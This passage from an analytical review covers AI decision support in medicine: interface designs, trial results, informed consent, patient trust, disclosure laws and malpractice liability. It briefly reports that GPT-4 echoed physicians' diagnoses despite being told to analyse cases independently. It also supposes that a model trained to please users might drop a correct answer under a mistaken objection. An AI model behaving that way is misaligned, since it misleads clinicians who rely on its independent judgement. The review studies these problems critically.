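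Friction can also make clinicians reject correct advice. In the earlier invented example, a persuasive explanation improved accuracy only if the AI was right more than 75% of the time, so friction with exactly the opposite effect would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than 75% of the time. Many current models are right more often than that, so friction that makes clinicians more reluctant to accept advice in general will often do more harm than good. With a good model, friction is worthwhile only if it reduces agreement with wrong advice much more than agreement with right advice.

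### Evidence in place of a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that decision-support software should stop making recommendations. In his "evaluative AI", the clinician names the diagnoses she is considering and the software sets out the evidence for and against each one, much as in the table comparing sepsis with a clot. Miller wants her to weigh this evidence before she reaches a conclusion, whereas an ordinary explanation is given to justify a conclusion the system has already produced.

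One difficulty with Miller's proposal is that the clinician may never name the right diagnosis. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study could rarely name the skin disease unaided, so they would often have asked for evidence about the wrong diseases. The software could add diagnoses of its own, but showing a diagnosis the clinician didn't ask about is already a mild recommendation. The proposal therefore suits clinicians who can usually produce a good list of possible diagnoses and need help choosing from it.

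Cabitza's "judicial" design deals with the missing diagnosis by having the system present a case for each of two competing answers, for the clinician to judge. But if a model is right 90% of the time and the screen gives both answers equal weight, a clinician who can't tell which case is better will be right at most half the time. Language models make this worse because they can write a decent case for almost anything. The Chinese medical students who saw an AI's top two drugs faced a similar trade-off, as they were misled less when the AI was wrong but gained less when it was right.

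Some clinical decisions have no answer that researchers can mark as right. A doctor treating sepsis in intensive care has to choose between giving more fluid and starting a drug that raises blood pressure, and nobody can know at the time which will work better for the patient. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers learn little about such decisions by counting how often doctors accept or reject advice. They treat an interface as a set of separate pieces of information, or cues, each of which can affect a different step in a doctor's thinking.

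The team designed eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. They interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using different combinations of cues to treat complex cases, either invented or past. The cues affected reasoning in different ways, such as by resolving a contradiction in the findings or bringing an alternative to mind. Physicians valued a cue when it was relevant to what they were deciding at that moment and added something they didn't already know.

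In one of the prototypes, the doctor selected a treatment plan and saw the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under it. This prediction is easy to misread. Doctors give aggressive treatment to sicker patients, so a plan can look dangerous in past records because of who received it. The prediction shows the effect of choosing a plan only if the developers have accounted for doctors' reasons for choosing it. The study examined how physicians reasoned and did not establish whether the cues led to better treatment.

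### Comparing the clinician's reasoning with the model's

In the best-known GPT-4 trial, physicians had to write their own questions, and access to the model barely helped them. Some of the same researchers then built a version that structured the conversation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, an hour to work through up to six of the cases from the earlier trial.

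Following a long set of instructions, GPT-4 analysed the case and then compared its diagnoses with the physician's in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the findings for and against it. The physician could then discuss any point with the system. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, physicians first answered on their own using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised their answers. In the other, they used the system from the start.

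| | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's second opinion | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians afterwards | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI consulted first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

Physicians' answers with AI scored higher than unaided answers, by 6.8 points when they consulted the AI second (95% CI 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points when they consulted it first (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second (1.1 to 16).

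In the second-opinion group, the AI's opinion also lowered scores in some cases. Graders gave up to four points per case for the final diagnosis and next steps. After physicians saw the AI's opinion, 52 cases gained a total of 102 points and 12 cases lost a total of 13. The gains far outweighed the losses, though this result depends on an AI that scored 87% by itself. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the design helps physicians catch a bad recommendation.

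Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design, since the model was no better than in the earlier trial. But physicians who consulted the AI first could skip the comparison table and did at least as well as those who saw it automatically, which casts some doubt on this. A simpler explanation is that a facilitator showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system, so nobody missed the model's answer by asking a poor question. The participants were also more used to such tools, with 8% using generative AI for the first time compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To find out whether the comparison matters, researchers would need one group that gets GPT-4's analysis without it and another that reconsiders its answers without AI, since a second look may help by itself.

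GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently and was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but they unexpectedly influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received them along with the case, compared with 3% when it went first. Physicians in the second-opinion group therefore often got their own opinion back, and one who took this for independent agreement would have counted her own evidence twice. A simple remedy is for the software to withhold the physician's answers until the model has finished its own analysis.

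One physician objected when the system described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever, and the system corrected its summary. Questioning should work this way, but a language model that has learned to please its users may also change its answer when the objection is wrong. A fair test would include both correct and mistaken objections and measure how often the model changes its answer in response to each.

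### Experts who probe and novices who don't

AICare, a system for following patients over many visits, lets clinicians explore a prediction without typing questions. It plots a patient's risk over time. Clinicians can hover over any visit to see the measurements behind it, or select a factor to see its history on top of the risk curve. A language model adds a written summary. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system in three Chinese hospital departments. Participants in nephrology predicted whether patients on dialysis would die within a year, and those in obstetrics predicted premature birth in women expecting more than one baby.

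The 16 participants included 11 physicians, an intern, two medical students and two nurses. Each judged five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the same records. With AICare they reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their judgements (p = 0.018). Greater confidence is useful only if accuracy rises with it. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight people, who were right in 29 of 40 judgements with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right on eight of the ten cases.

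In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones, and moved between past and current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts use the system to challenge its logic, while novices use it to organise their own analysis. If so, an interactive explanation would help novices least, although they most need protection from wrong advice.

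But the junior group in the recordings had only three people. The paper defines junior clinicians as those with five years' experience or less, and judging by its list of participants, only one of the three, a resident, qualified. The other two were probably the nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. The contrast could therefore be between doctors and nurses, whose work gives them different reasons to examine a mortality prediction. A difference by seniority is still plausible, and a study with 20 residents and 20 consultants could test it.

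Being able to explore also had drawbacks. Several participants found the chart cluttered after overlaying a few factors, and the average usability rating was 64 out of 100. A chief physician dismissed the written advice as "boilerplate".

### Explanations at the checking stage

Kraft and colleagues tested whether it is better to show AI advice from the start or only as a later check. Their participants were eight professional sleep scorers in Germany with at least four years' experience. Scorers go through overnight recordings and mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each participant scored four recordings, two with AI marks from the start and two in which the marks appeared only after the participant had finished alone. In one recording of each pair, the AI marks came with explanations, including how confident the AI was at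 each moment and which signals had influenced it.

Kraft and colleagues report that at the checking stage, explanations improved performance by about 30% over unexplained marks. Much of this figure comes from their calculation, which divided each scorer's F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of arousals found with the share of marks that are correct.

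| Checking stage | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The scorers' own F1 was only about 13% higher with explanations. The rest of the 30% came from the AI doing worse on the recording that had explanations, which made the scorers look better by comparison. Every scorer also saw the same recording in a given condition, so they may have done better with explanations only because that patient's arousals were easier for people to recognise.

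The standard of correctness matters even more. These scores measure agreement with the labels that Kraft and colleagues had used to train the AI, so a scorer could improve by copying the AI. When Kraft and colleagues used the scorers' consensus as the standard instead, the average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the scorers saw the AI's marks. By that standard, the scorers found more of the arousals after seeing the AI's marks (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their own marks was correct (44%, down from 51%). They added many of the AI's suggestions, especially when these came with explanations, and seldom removed a mark of their own.

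The explanations gave the scorers good reason to doubt the AI. A summary chart ranked breathing movements and pulse as the AI's most important signals, although professional guidelines define arousals by changes in brain waves. One scorer said the AI looked at very different data from a human scorer, and another suggested that it prioritise brain waves. Yet all eight called the explanations completely understandable, and on average they trusted the explained AI slightly more than their own manual scoring. One scorer thought that 95% of the AI's marks were right, but 62% matched the training labels and only 35% matched the consensus.

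Explanations also increased the median time from 18 minutes to 36 when the AI's marks were there from the start, and from 38 to 66 when the marks came later. The study required scorers to engage with the explanations, and some got faster with practice, so the added time might be smaller in routine use. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have AI help from the start. The fastest session took five minutes because the scorer looked only at the parts of the recording the AI had marked.

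### A track record instead of reasons

A doctor who can't judge the AI's reasons might still make good use of its record on similar patients. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 272 American adults, recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. Most of them received advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

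To estimate where the AI was likely to fail, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on its successes and failures. This model sorted people into groups, and for each person, participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. In the main task, the AI was wrong about 8 of 40 people. The researchers chose these eight cases so that the AI's record for the person's group looked worrying in four and reassuring in the other four.

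| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and record on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both also did slightly better than the AI's 80%, a result seen in few of the clinical experiments. The next table shows how these signals changed the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with seeing only its prediction.

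| Odds of following the AI | Confidence shown | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| AI wrong, signal gave a warning | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |
| AI wrong, signal looked reassuring | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

People used the signals sensibly, so the signals helped when they were informative and misled when they weren't. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record on similar cases were more likely to follow its mistake than people who saw only the prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the experiment to physicians and describes the record as especially valuable in those cases, which the figures don't support. The record did mislead people less than the confidence score in those cases, but the difference was not significant, and the confidence score led to slightly higher accuracy overall.

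A hospital would also need a better way of predicting errors. The second model correctly separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time. If it was equally accurate on both, it would flag about 40 of every 100 predictions, and the AI would still be right on 27 of those, so a flag would justify checking the advice again but not reversing it. The participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors rarely do, so they could find out how reliable the signals were.

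Another approach is to show a separate assessment for each source of data. A pneumonia system could give one assessment from the chest X-ray and another from the blood tests, and a doctor who saw them conflict would know to be careful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 online participants, again not clinicians, who judged used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them separately made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When they conflicted, showing them separately made no difference.

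The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. In a real system, two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right, so some extra trust would make sense. It is more worrying that people ignored the conflicts, because revealing them was the main reason for splitting the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict means for the AI's reliability.

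### Choosing when to ask

Questioning every piece of advice would take too long on most wards. If a full exchange with the system takes four minutes, questioning 100 alerts takes almost seven hours. A hospital could instead have doctors record a quick opinion before they see each alert, and open an exchange only when they disagree with the alert. If they disagree with 20 of the 100 alerts, the exchanges take 80 minutes, plus a few seconds to record each opinion.

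Opening the exchange only when the doctor and the AI disagree saves time, but it misses cases in which both make the same mistake. The software could catch some of these by also opening the exchange when the model has a poor record on similar patients, but it would still miss shared mistakes where the model's record is good. To look for those, the hospital would have to ask a second clinician to check a few randomly chosen cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed. That clinician would need to work without seeing either answer, since even GPT-4 tended to repeat a physician's diagnoses once it had them.

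## What should patients be told about AI advice?

A patient may also want to question AI advice, but can do so only if they know the doctor received it. Doctors seldom mention the automatic readings printed by electrocardiographs, even though these can affect treatment. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford ask whether the same practice should apply to newer AI tools.

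### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to a treatment after the doctor has explained what it involves, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without it. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) examines how American consent law applies to AI. To win a lawsuit over informed consent, a patient has to show that the doctor should have disclosed a particular risk and didn't, that the harm then occurred, and that the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have refused the treatment if warned. The patient also loses if an exception applies, such as an emergency.

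About half of American states require a doctor to tell patients what a reasonable doctor customarily would. The others require her to disclose whatever is material, meaning anything a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding whether to accept the treatment. A federal court adopted the patient-based standard in 1972, in the case of a young man whose surgeon had not mentioned that a back operation could paralyse him. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so the doctrine there wouldn't apply to a sepsis alarm.

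Cohen concludes that under either standard, doctors usually don't have to mention AI. A doctor also draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and no court expects her to list them. Cohen finds a few closer precedents. New Jersey's highest court let a man sue because a surgeon other than the one he chose had operated on him. California's highest court let a patient sue a doctor who had concealed plans to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. But software that informs a recommendation doesn't replace the surgeon, and hospitals usually adopt it to help patients. The precedents fit better if the doctor follows the software automatically, if the hospital bought it to save money, or if nobody can explain its output. A patient would also have a stronger claim against a doctor who falsely denied using AI when asked.

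Cohen wrote this six years ago, but the legal scholar Sara Gerke told Medical Economics much the same in 2025. She said there was little case law, and suggested that the more AI influences a treatment decision, the more doctors should explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje (2024) also stress that the law is uncertain, and propose building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together.

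### A surgeon who disagrees with the software

Cohen's main example is a man with prostate cancer whose surgeon recommends removing the prostate. Suppose her software recommended active surveillance instead (monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses). She has seen a new scan that the software didn't use, and she thinks the cancer is more dangerous than the software estimates. The table gives invented figures for 100 men like him.

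| Per 100 men | Software's estimate | Surgeon's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spreads under surveillance | 6 | 14 |
| Cancer spreads after surgery | 3 | 6 |
| **Spread prevented by surgery** | **3** | **8** |
| Lasting side effects from surgery | 30 | 30 |

The software's developers decided that a cancer spreading is five times as bad as a lasting side effect such as incontinence. The software estimates that surgery prevents three cancers from spreading, a benefit worth 15 side effects. Surgery causes 30, so the software recommends surveillance. The surgeon estimates that the benefit is worth 40 side effects, and on that estimate surgery is better.

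The patient may weigh spread against side effects differently from the developers. If he thinks spread is 20 times as bad as a side effect, he should choose surgery even if he accepts the software's estimate, but if he thinks it is only three times as bad, he should choose surveillance even if he accepts the surgeon's. He therefore needs the estimates more than either recommendation.

The surgeon can have this conversation without knowing how the software works. She can say that it recommended surveillance without data from the latest scan, and that she thinks the cancer is more likely to spread than it predicted. She can also say whether a regulator has reviewed the software and how accurate it has been for similar men, or admit that she doesn't know. If the software gives a recommendation without probabilities, she should say that she can't tell whether its recommendation differs from hers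 because of how it assesses the cancer or how much weight it gives to side effects. She shouldn't present its list of factors as the medical case for surveillance, because the list only describes what influenced the software's output.

The clinician would have less to tell her patient if she were following advice she couldn't justify. She could honestly say that the software recommends surgery and has usually been right about men like him, but that she has no medical reason of her own. He could reasonably accept that, as people accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, though he might well want another opinion first.

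Pozzi (2026) describes the main views on what a clinician should do when she and an AI disagree. Some writers think she should defer to the AI if it performs better, others think she should be free to overrule it, and Kempt and Nagel favour a second opinion. Deferring makes little sense here, since the surgeon has evidence the software lacks. A second surgeon could check her reading of the scan, preferably before hearing her conclusion or the software's output.

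If the doctor told her patient nothing about the software and the operation left him incontinent, he would probably still lose in court. She had warned him of that risk and described surveillance as an alternative, so she withheld only the software's recommendation.

### Risks, reasons and refusal

Several philosophers think doctors owe patients more than the law requires. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, Kiener (2020) argues that doctors must sometimes disclose the risks of cyberattack, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the AI's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems …?*, Hatherley (2024) rejects a general duty to disclose. Hatherley argues that hospitals shouldn't use a system so unsafe that patients need a warning, and that asking patients to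 accept the danger shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, developers and regulators who could reduce it. Hatherley adds that nobody expects doctors to disclose their own unconscious prejudices to patients.

This is a good argument against a general warning that AI can be biased, which gives a patient little to act on. It is weaker when a known limitation applies to the particular patient. Approved drugs have risks too, and doctors disclose the important ones. If a hospital knew that its software was right for 90% of white patients and 75% of Black patients, a Black patient would have good reason to want to know, even if the software was useful overall. Hatherley also expects heat maps to help clinicians notice when irrelevant information has influenced the output, but the heat maps did little to help in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

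*Race in the Machine*, a law review article, argues for reforming informed consent so that people of colour learn that medical AI probably reproduces unequal care. Cohen doubts that consent law can solve the problem, and cites an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Few people knew about the bias until researchers investigated, so an ordinary doctor could not have disclosed it. This is a strong reason to check systems before hospitals buy them, but it doesn't justify withholding a known fault from patients. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that disclosure can't replace an institution's duties of safety and justice.

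Bjerring and Busch are more concerned that doctors may be unable to give patients reasons. A patient might ask why the doctor diagnosed one condition and not another, and a doctor who had relied on an opaque system could answer only that the AI had produced that diagnosis. Hildt's more general worry is that people who get an unexplained output can decide only whether to rely on it. Hatherley replies that disclosing the use of AI wouldn't supply the missing reason, and that a doctor with no reasons of her own was wrong to give the AI so much influence.

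A patient who knows that the doctor has no independent reason for a recommendation can ask for another test or another doctor, even though, as Hatherley points out, disclosure doesn't make the system less opaque. Giving patients the AI's written reasons could make matters worse, since the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiments tended to follow fluent explanations, right or wrong.

Ploug and Holm argue for telling patients about AI involvement on the basis of their right to refuse or contest it. They say patients may refuse it because of rational concerns about where the technology is taking society, but can do so only if they know it is being used. Hatherley answers that a right this broad would also let patients refuse any other practice that raises rational concerns, such as insurers' control over treatment. Hatherley adds that the right would become impractical as manufacturers build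 AI into ordinary scanners, because hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment without it.

Their argument about contesting a diagnosis is harder to dismiss. They say that to contest one, patients need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how it and the doctor divided the work. A second opinion might protect patients better, since few may be able to assess such details, but it is much less useful if both doctors rely on the same software. Suppose each of two doctors is wrong about one patient in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one patient in a hundred. If both copy the same system, both will be wrong about one in ten, and the second opinion adds nothing. A patient who wants an independent view therefore has a reason to ask whether AI contributed to the first diagnosis.

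### What patients want, and how they react

In a 2024 Deloitte survey cited by EMARKETER, 80% of people wanted their doctor to tell them how AI was contributing to their care. *Medical AI: What shapes patient trust?* (Wighton, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests what patients would want to know. In it, 3,000 American adults assessed medical visits that differed in several features at once. The AI's performance affected their trust and choices most, but they also preferred visits with a clinician present, some form of oversight of the AI, and training data that represented the population. Doctors could tell patients about all of these features without being able to explain the AI's individual predictions.

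People may want to know whether their doctor uses AI and still think less of a doctor who does. In January 2025, Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for an invented family doctor. Its four versions said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or didn't mention AI (Patient Care Online). People rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them (Missouri Rural Health Information Center, 2025). The differences were small, according to Legal Reader. But Chen and Cui (2025) found in a randomised survey that AI-assisted diagnosis had a large negative effect on American patients' attitudes, whatever their politics.

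*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that come closer to a conversation with one's own doctor than an advertisement does. In them, 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, average trust in the decision was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the eye images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

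In the second experiment, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust when the doctor looked at it alongside the images, but made no significant difference when she assessed the images herself first. Patients seem to value the doctor's independence, and a doctor who does assess the images first can truthfully tell them so. However, the earlier experiments gave only weak evidence that working in this order improves doctors' accuracy.

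The risk of losing patients' trust is not a good reason for doctors not to tell them about the use of AI. If learning about it makes patients less willing to see a doctor, they evidently consider it significant. Hatherley objects that patients can also react to facts that shouldn't matter, and that a doctor in a homophobic society would have no duty to reveal that he was gay. A strong reaction therefore doesn't prove that information is material. But unlike the doctor's sexuality, the accuracy of a system that influenced the diagnosis is relevant to the patient.

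Surveys are also difficult to rely on because, as Cohen points out, people's reactions depend partly on how common they think AI is, which depends on whether doctors talk about it. Most American physicians now use AI in their work, so a patient who avoids one doctor for using it will probably end up with another who does.

### Telling patients about a disagreement

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay (2025) tested how 1,606 American adults respond when AI and a clinician disagree. Participants imagined having a scan for lung cancer and read one of four randomly assigned reports. They then rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose between another scan in six months and further imaging now.

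| Recommendations in the report | Agreement with radiologist | Chose what radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: imaging now | 4.01 | 47.9% |
| Radiologist: imaging now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 64.5% |

Madanay concludes that patients penalise radiologists who recommend less testing than the AI, but not those who recommend more. The penalty was at least partly reasonable. The AI put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% and the radiologist put it at 1% to 2%, so someone who hears both figures has more reason to worry. The conclusion that patients don't penalise radiologists for recommending more testing is uncertain, because nobody read a report in which a radiologist working alone recommended immediate imaging. Agreement might have been higher than 4.63 without the AI's milder recommendation.

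The prostate surgeon also recommends more than her software does, but she can take little reassurance from this experiment because removing a prostate is a far bigger step than having another scan. Participants who generally preferred to avoid medical intervention also agreed less than others did with the radiologist who wanted more imaging.

A smaller experiment, *When AI Disagrees* by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), has had more recent publicity. Its abstract reports that a simulated doctor seemed lazier when an AI agreed with the doctor, although agreement also made the recommendation more credible. Disagreement made the medical situation seem more uncertain, which in turn reduced trust. The researchers' 2025 conference abstract, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust in Their Doctors?*, also links laziness to agreement. Two news reports link it to disagreement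 instead, and are probably mistaken. Shannon's (2026) headline in *2 Minute Medicine* on 22 November 2026 stated that disagreement made the doctor seem lazier and increased uncertainty, and Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, by Tutella (2026), makes the same claim about laziness.

The 135 participants discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a common form of talking therapy and then offered to consult an AI assistant. According to Tutella, the effects appeared only when people found Dr. Alex human-like. The experiment shows how people might react to a disagreement in an online chat, but a man choosing between surgery and surveillance has much more at stake and would probably ask more questions.

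Chen suggests that doctors could raise a disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of their tools has highlighted a few points to explore. That might protect trust, but the man with prostate cancer could leave without realising that the software had recommended against his operation. Sundar, another of the researchers, would have doctors point out the disagreement and explain why it might have arisen. This is more honest, provided that the doctor knows the reason. The surgeon can explain this disagreement because she knows that the software wasn't given the scan.

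Telling patients that their doctor usually agrees with AI may not reassure them. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people viewed a doctor's profile. A statement that the doctor agreed with AI on 90% of diagnoses had no significant overall effect on the doctor's credibility, but it made the doctor seem less competent to people who didn't strongly believe that machines are accurate.

### Disclosure laws

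Some legislatures have gone further than the courts. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier* describes American rules as fragmented, and the Texas and California laws it names cover quite different situations. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's records. In Texas, the surgeon would have to tell her patient that she had used the software, but she wouldn't have to say what it recommended, which is what the patient most needs to know.

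California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a notice on messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written or spoken. The messages must disclose that AI produced them and explain how to reach a human. No notice is needed if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover advice that software gives to a doctor, so it wouldn't require the surgeon to mention the advice she received.

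Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them so. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't require anyone to reveal how the model works. Both provisions were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to inform people, to as late as December 2027.

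Whatever the date, neither provision covers much of medicine. Both apply only to uses on a list, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, classifying emergency calls, and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. The Danish system that listens for cardiac arrests would probably be on it. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the provisions don't cover devices that are high-risk for that reason alone. The man with prostate cancer would probably have to rely on his country's law on consent.

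## Who is accountable when a clinician follows or rejects AI advice?

A patient who knows that his doctor used AI may still not know who is accountable if the decision harms him. The answer depends partly on the kind of accountability. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have done, so two doctors who ignore the same alarm out of laziness are equally to blame, even if only one patient is harmed. A medical board can discipline a doctor for careless conduct, such as signing AI-written reports unread, whether or not anyone was harmed. A malpractice claim requires an injury and somebody at fault. In a product liability claim, the patient sues over a defect in the software and may not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, an article on Romanian practice, makes the same distinction between a radiologist's fault and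 a defect in the equipment.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient claiming malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Most arguments about AI concern the breach, which courts assess by tests that don't depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances.

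### Four cases

Suppose an AI reports a high risk of sepsis in the invented 71-year-old woman, whose doctor suspects a clot in the lung.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | The patient gets suitable treatment, so a claim is unlikely. | The patient may go without treatment she needs, so a claim is possible. |
| **AI wrong** | The patient may get the wrong treatment, so a claim is possible. | The doctor prevents an error, so a claim is unlikely. |

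Suppose an AI recommends antibiotics for a woman with a swollen calf. If the AI is wrong and the doctor follows its advice, she gets antibiotics while a blood clot goes untreated. Whether the doctor met the standard of care then depends on whether a reasonable doctor would have examined her legs, found the swelling and ordered a scan. If the AI is right and the doctor rejects its advice, she may deteriorate without antibiotics. The doctor could still have acted reasonably, because a swollen calf is a good reason to suspect a clot. To win a negligence claim, the woman would also have to show that earlier antibiotics would have helped her.

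Doctors can also face claims after following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. A doctor who correctly follows a sepsis alarm may prescribe an antibiotic to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A doctor may also reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, as many radiologists did in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

Courts have so far decided little about who is accountable. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so the best evidence comes from experiments with hypothetical cases.

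### How people judge a rejected recommendation

Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law, because it favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose.

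The treatment always harmed the patient, so the advice was bad whenever doctors accepted it and good whenever they rejected it. These two cases are the most likely to reach a court. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The table rearranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

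| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice got a lower rating than one who followed its advice and gave five times that dose. So ignoring unusual advice didn't protect doctors the way the scholars had expected.

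The American pattern held up three years later, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the AI's agreement now added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The difference between giving the standard dose against the AI's advice and giving the unusual dose on its advice was no longer significant. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so these changes may not mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

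The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. These 248 physicians were more lenient than the public. When the AI agreed with the doctor, they rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one. However, they all came from four academic hospitals, so they may not resemble the specialists courts appoint.

Ratings of reasonableness are also only indirect evidence of how a jury would decide, because real jurors hear competing expert witnesses. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although the likely verdict influences the settlement. About a third of the people who finished the 2020 survey failed its comprehension checks, but including them didn't change the results. All the ratings concern a single story in which only the recommendation and the doctor's choice varied, so they don't show how much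 a good reason for rejecting the advice would have helped the doctor.

If real courts behave similarly, doctors have a legal reason to accept standard advice even when they think it is wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's overall risk of liability also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's standard treatment would harm 10% of patients like hers, and that courts would find her liable for 30% of those injuries if she followed the AI but 50% if she rejected it. Following the advice gives her a 3% risk of liability. If her own plan would harm 4% of patients, rejecting the advice gives her a 2% risk, so the treatment she thinks is better for the patient is also legally safer for her. But if her plan would harm 8%, her risk rises to 4%, and she would be legally safer giving the treatment she believes is worse.

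### When the AI saw the bleed

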